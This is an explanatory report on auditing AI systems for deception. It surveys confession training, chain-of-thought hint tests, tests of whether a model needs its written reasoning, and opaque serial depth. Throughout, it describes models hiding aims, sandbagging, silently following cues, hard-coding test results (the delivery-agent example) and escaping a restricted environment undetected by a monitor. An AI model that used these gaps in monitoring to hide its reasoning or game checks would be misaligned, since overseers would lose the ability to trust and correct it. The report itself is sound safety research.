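The model appeared to confess less often on a test for sandbagging, which means deliberately performing below one's ability. The instructions said that a high score would prevent the model's deployment. The model often admitted giving wrong answers but did not say that it had done so to avoid this outcome. An auditor looking for deception needs to know that motive.

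In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) gave GPT-4.1 hidden aims, such as getting a user's email address while acting as a tutor, and told it not to reveal them. When they asked whether it had a hidden aim, it always denied having one. They then trained it on 770 short examples in which it answered a factual question, sometimes wrongly, and afterwards said truthfully whether its answer was correct. None of these examples concerned hidden aims, yet the trained model almost always admitted having one. Its F1 score, which combines the share of hidden aims detected with the share of admissions that were true, rose from 0 to 0.98. When questioned further, it revealed between 28 and 100 per cent of the details, depending on the task.

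### Missing and false confessions

A model can confess only what it can put into words. Li and colleagues had written the hidden aims into the model's instructions, so the model could repeat them. The researchers warn that a model might acquire an aim in training and pursue it without being able to describe it. Barak and colleagues similarly found that confessions failed more often when the model was confused than when it had misbehaved on purpose. A model may also answer honestly about everything on the auditor's list without mentioning a problem that is not on it.

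The argument that honesty earns a model more reward is weakest for misbehaviour that is hard to detect. The judge can use an admission to locate the fault, but has to find it unaided to reject a false claim of good behaviour. If the judge usually can't, lying may earn just as much reward. A model with a goal beyond the reward, such as avoiding retraining, would have a further reason to lie. There is little evidence on this so far. Li and colleagues instructed their model to keep its secret, but acknowledge that an instruction may be a fairly weak incentive.

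Some confessions are false. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), researchers questioned models with implanted unusual behaviours and a control model without them. The control also produced a specific, sinister-sounding confession about maximising engagement and collecting data, and the confession's details depended largely on the question. An auditor should therefore ask a comparison model the same questions and look for evidence of whatever the suspect model confesses.

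Confession training can also alter the system under audit. *Split Personality Training* (2026) notes that OpenAI's method and Li's both change the weights the model uses for its normal work, and proposes putting the honest persona in a separate add-on that is switched off during that work. After training in Li's experiment, the model followed its system instructions over a user's conflicting ones 61 per cent of the time, down from 72 per cent before. An auditor allowed to train a copy can leave the original unchanged and question the copy about the original's transcripts. Li and colleagues found that this detected hidden aims almost as well but recovered fewer details, and that a plausible cover story misled the copy more easily.

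## Testing whether written reasoning names what swayed the answer

Unlike a confession, a chain of thought comes before the answer, but it can still leave out what led to it. An auditor usually can't tell whether it has, because nobody knows the real cause. In the hint test, the tester avoids this problem by supplying a cause.

### How the hint test works

The tester asks a model a multiple-choice question and records the answer. They then ask the same question with a cue added, such as a remark that a professor favours option B. If the answer changes to B, the cue probably caused the change, and the tester checks whether the written reasoning mentions the professor. Otherwise, the tester sets the case aside. The disclosure rate is the share of the remaining cases in which the written reasoning mentions the cue.

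*CRoS* (2026), a paper on training models to reason more faithfully, gives a clear example of written reasoning that omits what swayed the answer. The researchers asked for the probability of getting exactly two heads in six coin flips, which is 0.234375, and attached a block of data that gave the answer as 0.24609375. One model wrote out the correct multiplication, 15 × 0.25 × 0.0625, but then reported the planted figure as the result. It didn't mention the data, so a reader who redid the multiplication would find the error but not the reason for it.

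Some answers would change even without a cue. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that this happened about 1 to 5 per cent of the time, compared with 10 to 30 per cent with a cue. A model that reached the cued answer by chance had no reason to mention the cue, so counting these cases makes its reasoning look less candid than it is.

The usual correction assumes that chance changes fall equally on every option the model did not choose at first. If a question has k options, one is the original answer and one is the cued answer, which leaves k − 2 others. The corrected disclosure rate is then

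D = m / (s − r/(k − 2))

where s is the number of answers that moved to the cued option, r is the number that moved to some other option, and m is the number of the s cases in which the reasoning mentions the cue.

Suppose a tester asks 1,000 questions with four options each. With the cue, 200 answers move to the cued option and 40 move to the other two options, about 20 to each. About 20 of the 200 therefore probably moved by chance. If the reasoning mentions the cue in 63 of the 200 cases, the uncorrected rate is 63/200, or 31.5 per cent. Leaving out the 20 chance moves gives a corrected rate of 63/180, or 35 per cent.

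The correction can be too small. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) points out that a model may have ruled out some options, so its second guess is more likely to be right than if it chose evenly among the others. METR gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 198 difficult science questions twice, without any cue. Of the 52 it got wrong the first time, it got 16 right the second time. If the cues in the invented example had pointed to right answers, and 60 of the 200 changes had happened by chance, the true disclosure rate would be 63/140, or 45 per cent. A tester can avoid most of this error by planting only wrong answers, and can measure the chance rate directly by repeating the questions without a cue.

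### What the early studies found

Turpin and colleagues (2023) introduced the method in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. In one test, the example multiple-choice questions in the prompt all had the correct answer in the same position. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025) report in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* that GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often picked that position even when it was wrong, and wrote detailed reasons that never mentioned the pattern. Accuracy fell by as much as 36 per cent.

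Those systems predate reasoning models. Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, tested two of the newer kind, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. They took questions from MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. They used six kinds of cue:

- an opinion from the user or an expert;
- an answer that the model had supposedly given earlier;
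- a visual pattern that marked one option;
- an answer in the question's metadata;
- scoring code that revealed the expected answer;
- an answer that came from unauthorised access to a system.

Claude's reasoning mentioned the cue in only 25 per cent of the cases where it had changed the answer, and DeepSeek-R1's in 39 per cent. The chains of thought that left out the cue tended to be longer, so lack of space does not explain the omissions. Disclosure was lower on the harder questions in GPQA, which is discouraging for anyone hoping to rely on written reasoning for difficult work.

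Chen and colleagues also tested whether reinforcement learning would improve disclosure. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that training that rewarded only correct results improved it modestly, and then the improvement levelled off. Disclosure was much worse when models could earn reward by following the cue without doing the task. They learned to use the cue more, but mentioned it less than 2 per cent of the time. This result bears most directly on the delivery agent, if its developer rewarded it only for passing tests.

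Unfaithful reasoning also occurs when nobody has planted a cue. Barez and colleagues describe two patterns that Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) documented. In one, a model makes a mistake and silently corrects it. It might calculate the longest side of a triangle as 16, then add up the sides a few lines later using the correct value, 13. In the other, a model solving a hard competition problem reaches the right answer through a leap that a careful mathematician would reject. In both cases, the text omits some of the work that produced the answer. A careful reader can see that a step does not follow, but has no such clue when an incomplete argument reads smoothly.

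The hint test checks for only one influence on an answer, and only when the answer changes. Meek and colleagues (2025) therefore combined faithfulness with verbosity, their term for whether the reasoning includes every factor needed to solve the task. According to Young, they found that a model can look faithful and still be hard to monitor because it omits key factors. The delivery agent would pass a hint test if it wrote that the tests expected certain charges, even if it left out its decision not to tell the shop.

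### The dispute over what these results mean

Barez and colleagues conclude that a chain of thought is neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretation of a model. For reasoning to be faithful, they require that its steps be sound, that the conclusion depend on those steps, and that the steps include everything relevant that caused the conclusion. Reasoning that omits a cue the model followed fails the last condition. It often fails the second too, because the model would have given reasons for whichever answer the cue favoured.

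They worry mainly that people will trust chains of thought more than they should. They estimate that about a quarter of 1,000 recent papers that used chains of thought treated them as a way to interpret models, including 16 of 42 papers on medical AI. They still see value in reading chains of thought, which can help users follow and check an answer, but argue that nobody should treat one as an explanation without further evidence, such as experiments on the model's internal activity.

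METR accepts that readers can't take everything in a chain of thought at face value, but thinks Barez and colleagues' standard is higher than most safety work needs. Like Korbak and colleagues, it expects a model to write out its reasoning mainly when it needs to. A model can understand "the professor says A" without writing anything down, so it's not surprising that the text doesn't mention the professor. The important question for safety is whether the text also omits things the model has to work out.

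To test this, METR wrote 131 clues of varying difficulty. The easiest stated the answer plainly, and the harder ones were small puzzles. One gave the answer as the length of a line of Latin text plus 4,002. METR attached the clues to competition-level maths problems with whole-number answers, which are impractical to guess. It kept only problems that the model had failed all ten times, so a correct answer almost certainly came from the clue. METR tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen 3 235B.

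METR collected 21,272 runs in which the clue was too hard for the model to decipher without writing out its reasoning. Only three had reasoning that plausibly neither showed the deciphering nor mentioned the clue. This standard is looser than the one Chen and colleagues used, because showing the deciphering is enough to pass. Suppose the clue is "7 + 8 × 2" and the model writes that it dreamed of multiplying 8 by 2 and then wondered what 16 plus 7 makes. This reasoning passes because the steps are visible, even though the model lied about where they came from. When METR counted only explicit mentions of the clue, the models were not reliably faithful even on hard clues.

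METR also gave the maths problem and the model's reasoning, but not the clue, to a second AI model and had it judge whether the first model had really solved the problem. The second model caught 99.3 per cent of the runs that used a clue and wrongly flagged 3.8 per cent of those that didn't. It did almost as well on the easiest clues, which the reasoning often didn't mention, probably because a model that can't solve a problem has difficulty writing a convincing solution, even if it can easily leave out the clue.

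These results come from artificial conditions. The models ignored many of the clues until METR forcefully instructed them to use the clues, and the honest runs involved different problems and prompts, which may have made them easier to tell apart from the other runs. METR also lists behaviours that may be simple enough to stay hidden, such as considering a job applicant's membership of a protected group, flattering a user, or acting slightly differently in a test.

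### Both views applied to the delivery agent

The shop's test file lists the three expected charges, and the delivery agent can copy them without working anything out. METR's finding about hard clues is therefore no reason to trust the agent's chain of thought. If that chain of thought describes a rounding error and never mentions the expected charges, an auditor should follow Barez and colleagues and not treat the description as an explanation.

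The same text can still be good evidence if the auditor reads it as METR's second model did. An agent that had really found a rounding error would probably have traced a charge through the function, seen where it went wrong and worked out the corrected figure. If the chain of thought contains the claim but none of this work, the auditor has reason to doubt the claim before looking at the code.

METR also suggests making bad behaviour harder, so that a model needs to write to manage it. For instance, an auditor can question two copies of a model separately, so that both have to tell the same lie. Here, the auditor could ask two copies of the agent which line of the function contained the rounding error. Two copies of one model may invent the same excuse, so agreement would prove little, but contradictory answers would be hard to explain away.

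The auditor can also run a hint test on the agent itself by assigning it the same repair many times and hiding the expected charges in half of the runs. The answer has "moved to the cue" when the code contains the three order numbers and their charges. This would almost never happen by chance, so the count needs no correction. The auditor then reads the reasoning from those runs and counts how often it mentions taking the charges from the tests.

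### Repetitions on newer models

In 2025, Anthropic's system cards reported that its newer models hardly used planted cues any more, which left the company without a working test of faithfulness. *Hint Based CoT Faithfulness Evals Still Mostly Work*, a post on research by an automated system at Redwood Research, disputes this. All 30 models it covers, up to Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, still followed some wrong cues. Newer Claude models did so less often than the ones Chen and colleagues tested, but far more often than the system cards implied. The post's author is about 85 per cent confident in the basic conclusions.

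Young tested 12 models whose weights are public, using 498 questions and Chen and colleagues' six types of cue. The reasoning acknowledged the cue in 69.7 per cent of the answers that the cue had changed, a much higher rate than the 2025 figures. The rate varied from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size was a weak predictor of it. Young's cues were more explicit than the originals, which probably accounts for some of the improvement. He also did not correct for chance.

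| Cue | Answers it changed | Reasoning acknowledged it |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this option is right | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| The question's metadata contains this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The scoring software expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Someone took this answer from the key without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% |

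Visual patterns changed too few answers to give a useful disclosure rate. The models disclosed cues that involved breaking rules more often than cues that put social pressure on them. This is mildly encouraging for auditors looking for cheating, but less so for those who suspect a model tells users what they want to hear.

Models also seem to disclose a cue less often when it points to the right answer. All 30 models in the Redwood study disclosed wrong cues more often than right ones, typically by 34 percentage points. Part of this gap was an artefact, because models sometimes corrected their own mistakes without needing the cue. The typical gap was still 19 points after the author removed questions that a model ever got right unaided. Young cites a similar but more extreme result from Cornish and Rogers, who gave DeepSeek-R1 logic puzzles and found that it acknowledged 94.6 per cent of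 harmful hints but less than 2 per cent of helpful ones. The charges in the shop's test file are correct, so the delivery agent has the kind of cue that models tend not to disclose.

The newest OpenAI models in the Redwood study, the GPT-5.6 family, followed wrong cues relatively often and rarely mentioned them. But the author could see only summaries of the reasoning for all the GPT and Gemini models and the newest Claude models, so the original reasoning may have mentioned some cues that the summaries left out.

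*CoT Monitoring Still Only Breaks on Simple Tasks* (Dhoot, 2026) supports METR's distinction between easy and hard cues. Dhoot tested 11 models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, on questions they could usually answer correctly. When the metadata stated a wrong answer, all 11 silently adopted it more often than they chose it without a cue. The difference ranged from 3 percentage points to 38 (GPT-5.5). When the models had to calculate the cued answer, the difference was at most 5 points. Dhoot notes that the models may have failed to decipher the harder cues or not tried to, so the result does not show that hard cues make models honest.

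Which tasks are easy or hard also depends on the model. Most of the 11 models needed to write out their working to multiply multi-digit numbers, but Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did not. An auditor who had established that a certain shortcut always shows up in the reasoning would have to check again for each new model.

### Cues that an agent finds for itself

Most hint tests put the cue in the user's message, but the delivery agent found the expected charges by opening a file. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested this difference in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies…*. In one scenario, a model gives its view on a county board's vote about resettling Afghan refugees, and the cue is the user's politics. The cue appears in either the user's message or a tool's output. It is either summarized plainly or left for the model to infer from raw material, such as Slack messages.

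Gema and colleagues also use a stricter measure, which counts only reasoning that states the model's decision to suit its answer to the user. Noting that the user is conservative and then arguing the conservative case throughout would not count without that statement. On this measure, all 15 models they tested disclosed less when the cue came from a tool than when it came from a message, by 8 to 77 percentage points. All 15 also disclosed less when they had to infer the preference. Instructing models to name the sources of relevant information narrowed the gap between tools and messages for seven of them, but in some cases mainly because they became less open about cues in messages.

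A disclosure rate from ordinary hint tests is therefore likely to be too optimistic for an agent. It also leaves out how often a model follows cues at all. Gema and colleagues combine the two:

silent following = following rate × (1 − disclosure rate)

A model that follows 40 per cent of cues and discloses 90 per cent of those cases follows a cue without disclosing it 4 per cent of the time. For a model that follows 10 per cent of cues and discloses 40 per cent of those cases, the figure is 6 per cent. The second model is harder to sway but has more undisclosed cases. Dhoot found no clear relationship between the two rates, so an auditor needs both.

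### A health answer from GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI reports a hint test on GPT-6 Astra called "Health Queries: Patient Opinion", in which the cue is apparently a view the patient holds. The cue shifted Astra's answers, but the chain of thought gave a rationale that looked independent of the cue, so a monitor that read only the reasoning had trouble detecting the influence. On several other tests, Astra's disadvantage compared with GPT-5.6 Sol came mainly from its shorter reasoning and largely disappeared when OpenAI compared chains of thought of equal length, but on this test the disadvantage remained.

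Astra's final answers, however, cited the cue more often than Sol's did. Young found the opposite pattern in his 12 models. A rough keyword search found an acknowledgement in about 87.5 per cent of their chains of thought but only 28.6 per cent of their answers. An auditor should therefore search the reasoning and the answer separately, because reading only one could lead to the wrong conclusion about either set of models.

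OpenAI describes the cue's effect as a shift in the distribution of answers, which limits what an auditor can say about any one patient. Suppose a model recommends a treatment in 50 of 100 runs without the cue and 70 of 100 with it. The cue accounts for about 20 of the 70 recommendations, but nobody can tell which 20. In the other 50, a rationale that doesn't mention the cue might be accurate. The test can show that the reasoning leaves out a real influence on the answers as a group, but it can't prove that any particular explanation is false.

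### Why disclosure rates are hard to compare

The measured disclosure rate depends on what the grader counts as a mention. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), Young gave the same 10,276 chains of thought to three graders. A search for set phrases found disclosure in 74.4 per cent of them. Adding a panel of three AI judges for the cases the search missed raised this to 82.6 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4, which judged whether the reasoning relied on the cue, found disclosure in 69.7 per cent.

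The graders disagreed most in cases involving the professor's opinion. The combined search and panel found disclosure in 97.3 per cent of these cases, and Claude found it in 53.9 per cent. Their agreement was barely better than chance, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.06, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The choice of grader also changed how the models ranked. Qwen3.5-27B came first of the 12 with the search and panel, but seventh with Claude.

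The same problem may explain why disclosure figures for DeepSeek-R1 differ so much. Chen and colleagues reported 39 per cent, while Young's graders gave it 74.8 and 94.8 per cent. The Redwood author also got a much higher figure than Chen and colleagues when Claude Opus 4.8 was the judge, but a similar one with Claude 3 Opus, which was released nearer the time of their study. An auditor can deal with this by writing down what counts as a mention before seeing any results, using at least two graders and reporting the range of their figures.

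Even a perfect grader can only establish that the written reasoning leaves out a cue. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava argue that the hint test wrongly counts incomplete reasoning as unfaithful. Any written account has to compress what happened inside the model, and it may omit one influence while describing others accurately. They found that many chains of thought that failed the hint test passed other measures of faithfulness, including more than half for some models.

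They also found that allowing models more computation when they answer greatly increased disclosure. An auditor can use this by rerunning a case. If a model's reasoning mentions a cue in a quarter of runs, and the runs are independent, five reruns have a 76 per cent chance (1 − 0.75⁵) of producing at least one mention. A mention would show the auditor what to look for in the original run, but it wouldn't show that the cue affected that run.

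A model that recognises the test may also disclose more often than it would in real use. For example, it may mention an answer key supplied with an exam question because it suspects a trap. Gema and colleagues found signs of recognition in less than 5 per cent of runs for 11 of their 15 models, but in up to 14.1 per cent for Kimi K2.6 when the user's message stated the preference outright. Excluding these runs hardly changed their results, but they could exclude only the runs in which the model wrote down its suspicion. An auditor can make recognition less likely by placing the cue where the system would normally come across one, such as in the shop's own test file that the delivery agent opened.

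## Testing whether the system needed its written reasoning

A hint test shows whether written reasoning mentions one particular influence, but not whether the model used the text at all. A model may settle on an answer in its activations and then write a page of reasons, any of which it could leave out without changing the answer. A step that the model has to write down to reach its answer is much harder to leave out. An auditor therefore needs to know how much the answer depended on the written reasoning before relying on a chain of thought that mentions no deception.

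### Four ways to interfere with the reasoning

One test is to change the written reasoning and see whether the answer changes. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tried this on a chatbot with 175 billion weights, using eight sets of multiple-choice questions. They collected 100 chains of thought for each question, usually three to six sentences long, and changed them in four ways.

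1. Cut the reasoning short. The tester keeps only the first sentence and asks for an answer, then keeps two sentences, and so on. If the model already gives its final answer after one sentence, the rest of the text probably came after it had made up its mind.
2. Insert a mistake. Another model rewrites one sentence so that it contains an error, and the chatbot continues from there. One question said that 30 per cent of a population own a television and that 24 per cent of those own at least four, which makes 7.2 per cent of the population. When the tester changed 24 to 20, the chatbot calculated 6 per cent, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67 per cent instead of 7.2. It was clearly using the text.
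3. Paraphrase it. A model that has not seen the question rewords the start of the reasoning, and the chatbot continues. If accuracy falls, the original wording may have carried information beyond its ordinary meaning.
4. Replace it with filler. The tester swaps the whole text for rows of dots. If the chatbot does better with the dots than with no reasoning, it is using the extra computation for work that the text never showed.

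In 2023, Lanham and colleagues found no sign of hidden content in the written reasoning. Paraphrasing hardly affected accuracy, and filler did not improve it. Results from the other two tests varied widely by task. In this table, a score of 0 means that interfering with the reasoning never changed the answer, and a score of 1 would mean that it always did.

| Questions | Score when cut short | Score with a mistake | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
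|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra problems (AQuA) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| Logic (LogiQA) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| Exams in many subjects (MMLU) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68% | 71% |
| Easy school science (ARC Easy) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

The reasoning changed the chatbot's answer more than 60 per cent of the time on the algebra problems, but less than 10 per cent of the time on the three sets of school science questions. The chatbot therefore rarely needed its written reasoning to answer the science questions.

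These percentages are now mainly of historical interest, because today's reasoning models write much longer reasoning and learn to do so through reinforcement learning. The effect of model size remains more relevant. On seven of the eight tasks, reasoning changed the answers of a model with 13 billion parameters more often than those of the model with 175 billion. The larger model could more often answer without written reasoning, so it depended on it less.

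The mistake test is also hard to interpret, because if the answer stays the same, the model may have ignored the text, or it may have noticed the error and corrected it. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) uses this kind of test but deletes everything after the altered step, so the model cannot correct it in writing. A chain of thought that passes all four tests avoids some known failures but, as Lanham and colleagues acknowledge, may have others that nobody has thought to test.

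An auditor who can read and edit the delivery agent's raw reasoning could cut it off right after the agent opens the test file, then have the agent write the code immediately. If the code still contains the three order numbers, the agent didn't need the later paragraphs about a rounding error to take the shortcut.

### Text a model uses and text it needs

The logic-question results in the table show that a model can use its written reasoning without needing it. Cutting the reasoning short changed the answers fairly often, yet the full reasoning raised accuracy by only one percentage point. To test whether a model needs its written reasoning, an auditor has to turn it off and see whether the model can still do the task.

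In *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*, Emmons, Jenner and colleagues (2025) distinguish reasoning as rationalisation, which justifies an answer the model already has, from reasoning as computation, which the model needs to get the answer. The omissions in hint tests mostly involve rationalisation. The researchers then set tasks that the models could do well only by writing out their reasoning. According to the summary in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026), the models struggled to succeed at these tasks while evading a monitor.

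OpenAI found something similar when it tested GPT-6 Astra on hard maths problems that take the model between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens to solve. Astra solved some of them alongside other work while trying to avoid notice, but a monitor that read all of its writing and actions detected the maths every time.

*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) divides the need for written reasoning into levels and tests four models from the Qwen-3 and Gemma-4 families. Monitoring failed in some cases at all three levels it tested. This could happen because a model may need to write down a long calculation but not its reason for choosing that calculation, and the reason is what someone looking for deception most wants to read.

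### Measuring how far a model can get without writing

Researchers cannot test every possible deception with the reasoning turned off, so they have also looked for a limit in the model's design. Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind formally defined opaque serial depth, the measure of unreadable computation that Redwood Research wants companies to publish.

To calculate the depth, they break the model's work into simple operations on one or two numbers. Operations that don't depend on each other can happen at the same time, and the depth is the length of the longest chain in which each operation has to wait for the one before. Adding four numbers has a depth of two, because the computer can add two pairs at once and then add the results. Adding n numbers has a depth of about log₂ n.

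The smallest example is a network with one input, two layers of four units and one output. The first layer multiplies the input by a weight and applies a simple function, for a depth of 2. The second multiplies (1), adds four numbers (2) and applies the function again (1), for a depth of 4. The output multiplies and adds four numbers, for a depth of 3, which brings the total to 9.

The same result can sometimes come from a shallower arrangement of operations, so the formal definition takes the shallowest:

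depth(f) = min over circuits C of (longest path through C)

Here f is the function the network computes, and C is any arrangement of simple operations that computes f without becoming unreasonably large. Finding the minimum is usually impractical, so published figures are upper bounds. For a language model, the count restarts at every point people can read, such as a written token.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated bounds for Google's Gemma 3 models, ranging from 4,490 operations for the smallest to 11,662 for the largest. Text length has little effect on these bounds. The bound for the largest model is 11,322 + 20 log₂ T, where T is the number of tokens, so doubling the number of tokens adds only 20 operations.

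The number of layers matters much more, and so does using them repeatedly. A looped transformer sends its activations through the same layers several times before it writes a token. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), of Redwood Research, give an approximate formula for a standard transformer in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*:

depth ≈ L × (4 log₂ d + log₂ S + 17)

where L is the number of layers, d is how many numbers represent each token inside the model, and S is the length of the text in tokens. Both logarithms are rounded up. Take an invented model with d = 8,192 and S = 131,072. Each layer contributes 4 × 13 + 17 + 17 = 86 operations.

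| Design | Calculation | Depth between written tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 60 layers, used once | 60 × 86 | 5,160 |
| 120 layers, used once | 120 × 86 | 10,320 |
| 60 layers, used twice | 2 × 60 × 86 | 10,320 |
| 60 layers, used eight times | 8 × 60 × 86 | 41,280 |

Two loops through 60 layers are therefore no deeper than an ordinary model with 120. The concern is that developers can easily add loops. Sheffield and colleagues found no open-weight model with a written chain of thought that had a depth above 17,000, and open models' depth has grown slowly for years. Other designs could be much deeper. If a model fed its final activations back into its first layer instead of writing a token, 1,000 such steps would multiply its depth by 1,000.

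### Deciding what counts as readable

A model's calculated depth can be very high or ordinary, depending on which steps the person calculating it treats as readable. DiffusionGemma, a Google model, drafts a whole block of text at once and refines it over up to 48 steps, passing draft tokens and lists of numbers from one step to the next. In *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) calculated a bound on its depth. The bound is 608,016 if people cannot read what passes between steps and 23,571 if they can. These are 28.6 and 1.1 times the 21,235 calculated for the corresponding ordinary Gemma 4 model.

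Engels and colleagues make a good case for the lower figure. They reduced the lists of numbers to a few likely tokens for each position, and the model did just as well on standard tests. The most likely of these tokens were mostly guesses at the final word in that position or a nearby one. DiffusionGemma was also about as monitorable as Gemma 4. Even the higher figure overstates normal use, since the model usually stops after 12 to 16 steps. But the researchers warn that a different design, or much more reinforcement learning, could make the intermediate steps opaque.

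Sheffield and colleagues would still give DiffusionGemma a high depth. Their rule counts a step as readable only if the model first learned to produce it by imitating material people understand, and the developer has not since added other kinds of output. This lets a developer calculate the depth before training starts. But the rule ignores what training does to the text, so a chain of thought that has turned into gibberish still counts as readable. An auditor who receives a depth figure therefore has to ask which steps the developer counted as readable, and read some of them.

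Depth figures also depend on how they are calculated. Google's automatic calculator gives figures about 28 per cent higher than careful calculations by hand. Sheffield and colleagues recommend that developers who keep their designs secret report depth as a multiple of a public model's depth, calculating both the same way.

Auditors with other access to a model may still be able to monitor it when its reasoning is hidden. In *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026) compared models that write their reasoning with models that reason in hidden states, looking for signs that a model had relied on a hint. Success depended more on the task, and on how much of the model's internals the monitor could use, than on whether the reasoning was written. This is encouraging for auditors with white-box access but doesn't help those without it.

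### GPT-6 Astra with its reasoning turned off

Measurements this autumn suggest that the best models need much less written reasoning than they did a year ago. GPT-6 Astra can do a wider range of tasks without a chain of thought. Some of these tasks require it to give a number immediately, so it cannot move its working into the answer or into commands.

AISI expressed the change as a time horizon, its estimate of how long a person would need for problems that a model solves half the time. It used competition maths problems and allowed the models no written working. The system card gives time horizons of 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.9 for Astra, an 8.6-fold increase that OpenAI rounds to about an order of magnitude. AISI cautions that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate its figure.

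*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* makes it less likely that contamination explains the whole increase. It used a broader set of tasks, including puzzles and chains of look-ups, and estimated that Astra's horizon was probably 15 to 40 minutes. The range is wide because Astra solved nearly every task. Using data up to April 2026, the same researchers had forecast that models might pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. Astra reached roughly 30 minutes in September 2026.

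On 2 December, AISI published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a blog post on the technical report by Taylor and colleagues. The report found that many properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, AISI now puts Astra's horizon at about 40 minutes, compared with no more than about 6 minutes for the earlier models it tested. Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

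When a model doesn't need to write, an auditor has to rely more on its actions, and AISI found those less revealing too. In a simulation, AISI told models to leave a restricted computing environment while a monitor watched only their actions. In the most weakly protected environment, 45 per cent of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15 per cent for earlier models. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards off, and the 45 per cent figure excludes the 64 per cent of runs in which the model refused. The monitor caught nearly all the attempts that required the most complicated actions.

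A maths horizon of half an hour doesn't mean that Astra can silently plan any deception a person could plan in that time. The model fails half of the competition problems at that horizon, and those problems are self-contained. A deception may depend on what a user believes or how a system responds, which the model has to discover as it goes. But an agent can also plan one step at a time, reading the result of each before deciding on the next, so a long deception may need only short stretches of silent reasoning.

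### What OpenAI has said about recurrent depth

The Information first reported that Astra had a looped design, also called recurrent depth, shortly before the model's release. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the depth of computation in the company's current models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4" (quoted in *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*). According to Gizmodo, he called the reporting "confused" but did not deny that OpenAI had used the technique. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI researchers also said the company had put limits on the looped architecture. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the model, acknowledges the fall in monitorability but does not mention recurrent depth.

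Pachocki's statement rules out the most alarming designs, such as one that reasons in activations for thousands of steps. It reveals less about the change from one model to the next, because he compared Astra with GPT-4, which came out in 2023. Sheffield and colleagues think OpenAI's best models before Astra may have been as deep as GPT-4 or somewhat shallower. If so, Astra could be two or three times as deep as its predecessor and still fit his description. That would be a large increase by the standards of open models, though far smaller than the increase in Astra's time horizon.

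The depth figure also depends on how OpenAI counts. A transformer stores results from earlier tokens and uses them to process later ones. If a looped model could use results from the last loop on one token in the first loop on a later token, activations could carry a computation from token to token, and the computation's depth would grow with the length of the text. OpenAI has not published enough detail for outsiders to check whether Astra's design allows this.

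*Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth*, a post about such designs, questions whether OpenAI's figure is useful at all. In a small test without written reasoning, Astra's horizon was roughly four times GPT-5.6 Sol's and seven times GPT-4's. If Astra's depth is less than twice GPT-4's, depth as OpenAI defines it is a poor guide to what the model can do without written reasoning. The test can't show whether the definition is at fault or Astra makes better use of each layer.

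Some evidence supports the second explanation. In their study of monitorability across the model lifecycle, Pachocki and colleagues found that how well models perform without a chain of thought closely follows improvements in pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Raschka, who writes about how language models work, points out that looping does not itself suppress a chain of thought, and that making a model larger could also reduce how much it needs to write. An auditor therefore can't assume that a model with a conventional design still needs its written reasoning.

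Outsiders have few ways to separate these causes. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) sets out to test whether more loops make a model less monitorable, but its researchers knew of only one open-source family, Ouro, that reasons well and lets them vary the number of loops. OpenAI could run a more relevant comparison on its own models. In the system card, OpenAI says it is quite confident that architecture did not cause Astra's greater control over its chain of thought, but it does not say the same about Astra's ability to work without one.

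### Testing an agent without its reasoning

Since depth is such a rough guide, an auditor should measure what the particular system can do with its reasoning turned off. OpenAI has no plans to let customers turn off Astra's reasoning, so the auditor would have to ask OpenAI for that setting.

The auditor could then give the delivery agent the same repair 100 times with its reasoning on and 100 times with it off. Suppose it special-cases the three orders in 40 runs with reasoning and 38 without. The agent doesn't need to write out its reasoning to take the shortcut, so the absence of a plan from its chain of thought is almost no evidence of honesty. The auditor should also read the code comments, commands and final reports from the runs without reasoning, because the agent may have written its reasoning there. If it did, the runs show only that it can reason in writing elsewhere.

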